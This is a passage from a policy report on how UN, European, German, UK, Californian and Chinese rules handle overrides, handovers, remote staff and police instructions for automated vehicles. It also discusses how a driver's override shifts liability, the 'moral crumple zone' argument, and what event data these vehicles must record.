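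### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems at Level 3 and above. Their technical requirements are largely the same, but their legal effects differ. Countries that apply UN Regulation No. 185 accept one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country follows its own process to adopt some or all of the template, and if it concludes that it can't, it explains why to the forum in writing.

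Neither set of rules binds carmakers yet. Regulation 185 cannot take effect before late January 2027 because the UN's objection period has not ended, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that it would take effect in about a month. A separate guidance document will explain the rules without adding obligations. The forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

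The rules contain few fixed tests. Instead, the manufacturer writes a safety case, a documented argument that its system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human, and an authority or assessor reviews it. The manufacturer's decisions about overrides are therefore part of its safety case.

That gives carmakers room to restrict overrides. Regulation 157, the earlier rule for Level 3 lane keeping, generally lets the driver override the system, with exceptions when a collision is imminent. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the January drafts, says systems must guard against foreseeable misuse, for example by disabling the manual controls during automated driving. In such a car, the person in the driver's seat could not override the system with the pedals and would have to ask it to hand over control.

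AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that the rules distinguish features that need a fallback user, who must take over on request, from features that don't. Before handing over control, the system must check that the fallback user is ready. The adopted test includes touching the steering wheel and looking at the area relevant to driving, which the guidance divides into the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display. The test can show that someone is ready to drive, but not that they are right to want control at that moment.

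In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council asked for changes. They were concerned that manufacturers could misread the text as requiring the system to begin a handover whenever the user requests one. GlobalAutoRegs summarises their proposals:

- A system that needs no fallback user would begin a handover only if it judged the user available to drive.
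- During the handover, the system would reduce its control gradually as the user took over, and could increase it again if the vehicle responded unsafely.
- If the user wasn't ready in time, the system would end the handover and explain why. If the user had requested the handover, the system could carry on driving instead of stopping.
- The car would suspend any film or other activity that it allows only during automated driving.

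The second proposal would put a form of graded control into international rules. It would probably make handovers safer, but the user and the system would both be driving for a few seconds, and a court would find those seconds the hardest to judge. Any change may be years away, because the group responsible for amendments first meets on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

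### Remote staff and police

The UN rules are vaguer about people outside the car. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* counts 19 references to remote support in the text prepared for the June vote. That text defines only one kind, remote termination, which is a command that disables automated driving features until somebody lifts it.

The text also uses the terms "remote intervention" and "remote interaction". A proposed explanation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes both as help with tactical decisions, such as when to overtake, while the system keeps performing the whole driving task. That matches what this report calls remote assistance. In October the United Kingdom proposed separate categories for remote assistance and remote driving. It also suggested possible new requirements for what a vehicle does when expected remote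 support doesn't arrive.

The European Commission's 2022 rules for driverless vehicles are more specific. A remote worker may tell the vehicle to stop, or confirm a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes while stationary. If the vehicle has already made an emergency stop, the worker may also ask it to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h. The worker may never drive the vehicle, so Tesla's practice of letting remote staff drive at up to 16 km/h would fall outside these rules.

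Limiting remote staff to confirming what the vehicle proposes rules out many dangerous commands, but it can't stop a person from approving a bad proposal. In the Austin school bus case, the car was standing still, and the worker made the mistake while only responding to its prompt.

Police and road workers can also instruct a vehicle, for example to pull over, avoid a road or stop after a collision. Under the UN rules, an automated driving system must have strategies for detecting and responding to such instructions. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs (2026) would let a Level 3 car hand control to its fallback user. A manufacturer could also use remote staff or let the officer drive. A later proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would also accept switching off the system so that somebody else can carry out the instruction.

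An officer may need a vehicle to pass a red light or break another traffic rule, but shouldn't need it to hit anyone. A manufacturer can therefore rank police instructions above traffic rules but below collision avoidance. Recognising a genuine officer is harder, because anyone can buy a reflective jacket.

### National answers

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires every driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who can monitor it remotely. When the vehicle can't continue within its rules, it proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that the vehicle recognises as dangerous to people, the vehicle must refuse and bring itself to a safe stop. The supervisor can also switch off the automated driving at any time, which brings the vehicle to a safe stop.

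The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, pays for injuries regardless of fault, up to €10 million per accident. The keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor, who is personally liable only if at fault. Germany's 2017 law on Level 3 cars instead requires that the driver be able to override or deactivate the system at any time. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the exceptions that Regulation 157 allows.

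The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person who sits where they could take control but isn't driving. The company behind the self-driving system is responsible for how the car drives. Prosecutors can't charge the user-in-charge with an offence such as dangerous driving for what the car does by itself. That protection ends when the user takes control or fails to respond in time to a request to do so. For a car with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator takes on responsibilities such as dealing with breakdowns. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

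This gives the user a legal reason to leave the controls alone. If the car brakes for a shadow, a user who does nothing keeps the protection, while one who presses the accelerator becomes the driver and may have to defend that decision. People judge emergency braking poorly, so discouraging overrides may often be right, but it would also discourage a user who can see that a lorry behind isn't going to stop.

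California has focused on emergency services. Since 1 July 2026, state law has required driverless cars to carry a two-way voice link so that police and firefighters can speak to a remote worker. Officials can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. That is fast enough to clear a street before an evacuation, but slow for a fire crew when a car has stopped on their hose. Because a driverless car has no driver to ticket, police can send the manufacturer a notice when the car breaks a traffic law. California's 2018 rules for testing driverless cars also require a remote operator to hold the right class of driving licence.

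As of May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule in force specifically for automated driving systems, according to Inside Global Tech. NHTSA has since begun updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs lists remote assistance and emergency responders among the possible chapters of the update, and NHTSA is accepting comments until July 2027. For now, state law and the courts decide most questions about who answers for an override.

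China's delegate told the UN working party in January 2026 that its national rule builds on the draft global regulation and adds more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). China is already more specific than the UN on staffing. Its transport ministry's 2023 guidelines let driverless taxis use remote safety staff, but require at least one person for every three vehicles. Waymo has about 70 people on duty for nearly 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 40. Under the Chinese ratio, the same fleet would need about 1,000. The comparison is loose, because Waymo's staff answer questions instead of watching the cars.

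In China, Shenzhen's 2022 regulations make the driver of an automated car liable for an accident in which the car is at fault. If the car has no driver, its owner or manager pays the victim first and can then recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the accident.

### How an override changes liability

In a Level 2 car, an override barely changes who is responsible. The driver was already responsible for the car and remains so afterwards, unless a defect in the car contributed to a crash.

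In a Level 3 car, an override can move responsibility from the company to the driver within a second, so the law can hold the wrong party responsible if it considers the wrong moment. In the Tempe crash, the operator disengaged Uber's system 0.02 seconds before impact. If the law considered only who had control at impact, she would have counted as the driver instead of Uber's software.

NHTSA's crash-reporting order avoids this problem. A company must report a qualifying crash if the automation was active at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The order covers only reporting, but courts could take the same approach to liability by asking who was in control when the crash was last avoidable, and whether the person who took over had enough time to avoid it.

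Liability also affects which overrides a manufacturer offers. In the earlier model, a constraint that is wrong 20% of the time does less harm if drivers can't override it. But if the manufacturer pays for false braking and drivers pay for bad overrides, the manufacturer saves money by allowing the override, even though that does more harm.

When the constraint is wrong 80% of the time, allowing the override reduces total harm, but a manufacturer that pays for bad overrides and not for false braking has a financial reason to block it. Only a manufacturer that pays for both kinds of error has a financial reason to choose the safer design, whether that means allowing the override or blocking it. Reputation, regulation and customer demand also influence the choice.

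### Blaming the nearest person

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people tend to blame the human closest to an automated system when the system as a whole fails. She calls that person a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include Air France Flight 447, whose pilots had to take over when the automation stopped working normally and gave them confusing information.

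The Tempe crash partly fits Elish's argument. Uber had removed several safeguards, yet prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But she had neglected her job of watching the road, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat. Elish argues that the operator's failure should not hide Uber's.

A driver who cancels correct braking is a difficult case for the argument, because the driver's action helped to cause the crash. If the driver saw the pedestrian and accelerated anyway, it is right to blame the driver. If the driver pressed the wrong pedal, as in Paris, responsibility depends largely on the car's design. A carmaker shouldn't escape responsibility by blaming the driver if its system treats a panicked press as a decision to override the brakes.

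The argument is much stronger when a driver fails to cancel false braking. Most of the Ingolstadt drivers failed too, so a court that blames a driver for this demands something most people can't do. Having an override can even weaken the driver's legal position, because the manufacturer can say that the driver had a way to prevent the crash and didn't use it.

The driver of another car may also be blamed. In a rear-end collision, insurers and courts commonly start by assuming that the driver behind was following too closely. If an automated car brakes for no reason and is hit from behind, the other driver may have to pay for the damage unless they can show that the braking was unnecessary.

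One reply to Elish is that strict manufacturer liability would remove the problem. If the manufacturer paid for every crash its automation contributed to, whether or not anyone had been careless, victims wouldn't need to find a person to blame. Unlike a driver, the manufacturer can also spread the cost across its customers and change the design.

European law is moving some way towards this. A new EU product liability directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. The victim still has to show that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a third party, such as the driver, contributed to the harm, that doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a crash like the one in Paris involved a car covered by the directive, and a court found the car's override defective, the cyclist's family could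 claim the full amount from the manufacturer.

Proving a defect may become harder as more carmakers use a single learned program for the whole driving task. Japan warned the UN group in October 2026 that such systems make it difficult to find the root cause of an accident. The directive lets a court presume a defect when one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

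Strict liability for manufacturers would solve most of the compensation problem but not the problem of blame, since a prosecutor could still charge a driver after the manufacturer had paid. It would also need an exception for drivers who override the car deliberately and recklessly, or manufacturers would have to pay whenever someone used the override to race. Applying that exception requires knowing what the driver did and what the car was showing them at the time.

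### What regulators can require in advance

Regulators could start with the thresholds that decide when a pedal press counts as an override, which manufacturers now choose. A stronger rule would require trials with ordinary drivers, including some who believe they are pressing the brake. Manufacturers would have to report how often their design treats a mistaken press as an override and how often it rejects a deliberate one. Test laboratories could then compare cars on these error rates.

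Regulators can also require manufacturers to write down which rules take priority over others. The European Commission's 2026 rules on automated valet parking require something similar for roles. The operating manual must name everyone needed to run the system safely, allocate their tasks and include strategies for unexpected incidents. The manufacturer alone is responsible for meeting the technical rules, whoever runs the car park, so it can't pass that duty to a contractor. This doesn't determine who must compensate a victim.

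The Commission also requires override tests from both outside and inside the car. In the inside test, a person uses the controls while the car is parking itself, and the car must then continue "according to the declared strategy of the manufacturer". A car could pass this test even if the declared strategy is a poor one.

Regulators can set training and access standards for remote staff. Germany requires technical supervisors to have a technical qualification and a driving licence. Neither requirement would obviously have helped the worker in Austin, who had to recognise a school bus with its lights flashing. Training staff on the specific questions that vehicles send them, including some with deliberately misleading scenes, seems more useful.

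Access control matters because a remote command can reach many vehicles at once. A hacker or dishonest employee could endanger one car with a false approval or stop a whole fleet in traffic with a false remote termination. Giving each worker authority over only the vehicles with an open request for help limits the risk from false approvals. Requiring two people to approve any fleet-wide command would limit the risk of a false shutdown, but would add some delay in a real emergency. The European Commission's October proposals to the UN group include a recovery plan for fleet-wide failures.

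### Records of who commanded what

Regulation 157 requires a Level 3 car to record each time the system is switched on or off, and whether the driver switched it off with the off switch, the steering wheel or a pedal. The car must also record requests to take over, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and every time it reduces or suppresses the driver's input. An investigator can therefore find out that the car overrode the driver, even if the driver didn't notice.

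The recorded times need only be accurate to within a second. When several events share a timestamp, the record must show their order, so an investigator can tell whether the driver pressed the accelerator before or after the emergency braking began. But the record may not show whether the driver had 0.2 seconds to respond or 0.9, which could determine whether it is fair to blame them. A crash recorder that stores pedal positions several times a second can supply some of the missing timing.

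The new UN rules also require data storage. A May 2026 proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would add images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. In Tempe, that would have covered the full 5.6 seconds from the first radar detection to the impact. However, the United Kingdom has pointed out that the data storage rules leave out remote termination. An investigator might therefore see that a car stopped driving itself without learning that somebody had ordered it to.

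Germany's law covers remote commands better. The keeper of a driverless vehicle must store the times when a supervisor approved a manoeuvre, the commands the vehicle received from outside, and details of the connection such as its delay. In a case like Austin's, those records would help settle whether a slow connection had misled the worker. Investigators would also need the images on the worker's screen and the software's estimate of whether the signals were active. The car didn't crash in Austin, so a recorder that saves data only after a collision would have saved nothing.

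Records of single events can't show how often overrides are right. To measure that, companies would have to report every intervention, including those that ended well, along with miles driven and requests made. The UN's reporting items include cases where a vehicle needed remote interaction to get through a situation. But according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the group drafting the guidance agreed not to explain that item, so two companies could count the same kind of event differently.

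Companies have a reasonable objection to publishing raw counts of help requests. A car that drives cautiously and often requests help would look worse than one that drives recklessly and never does, and a company might respond by making its cars request help less often. Regulators could reduce that incentive by also collecting the number of wrong answers and by checking a random sample of exchanges themselves. They could publish the error rate while keeping the footage confidential.
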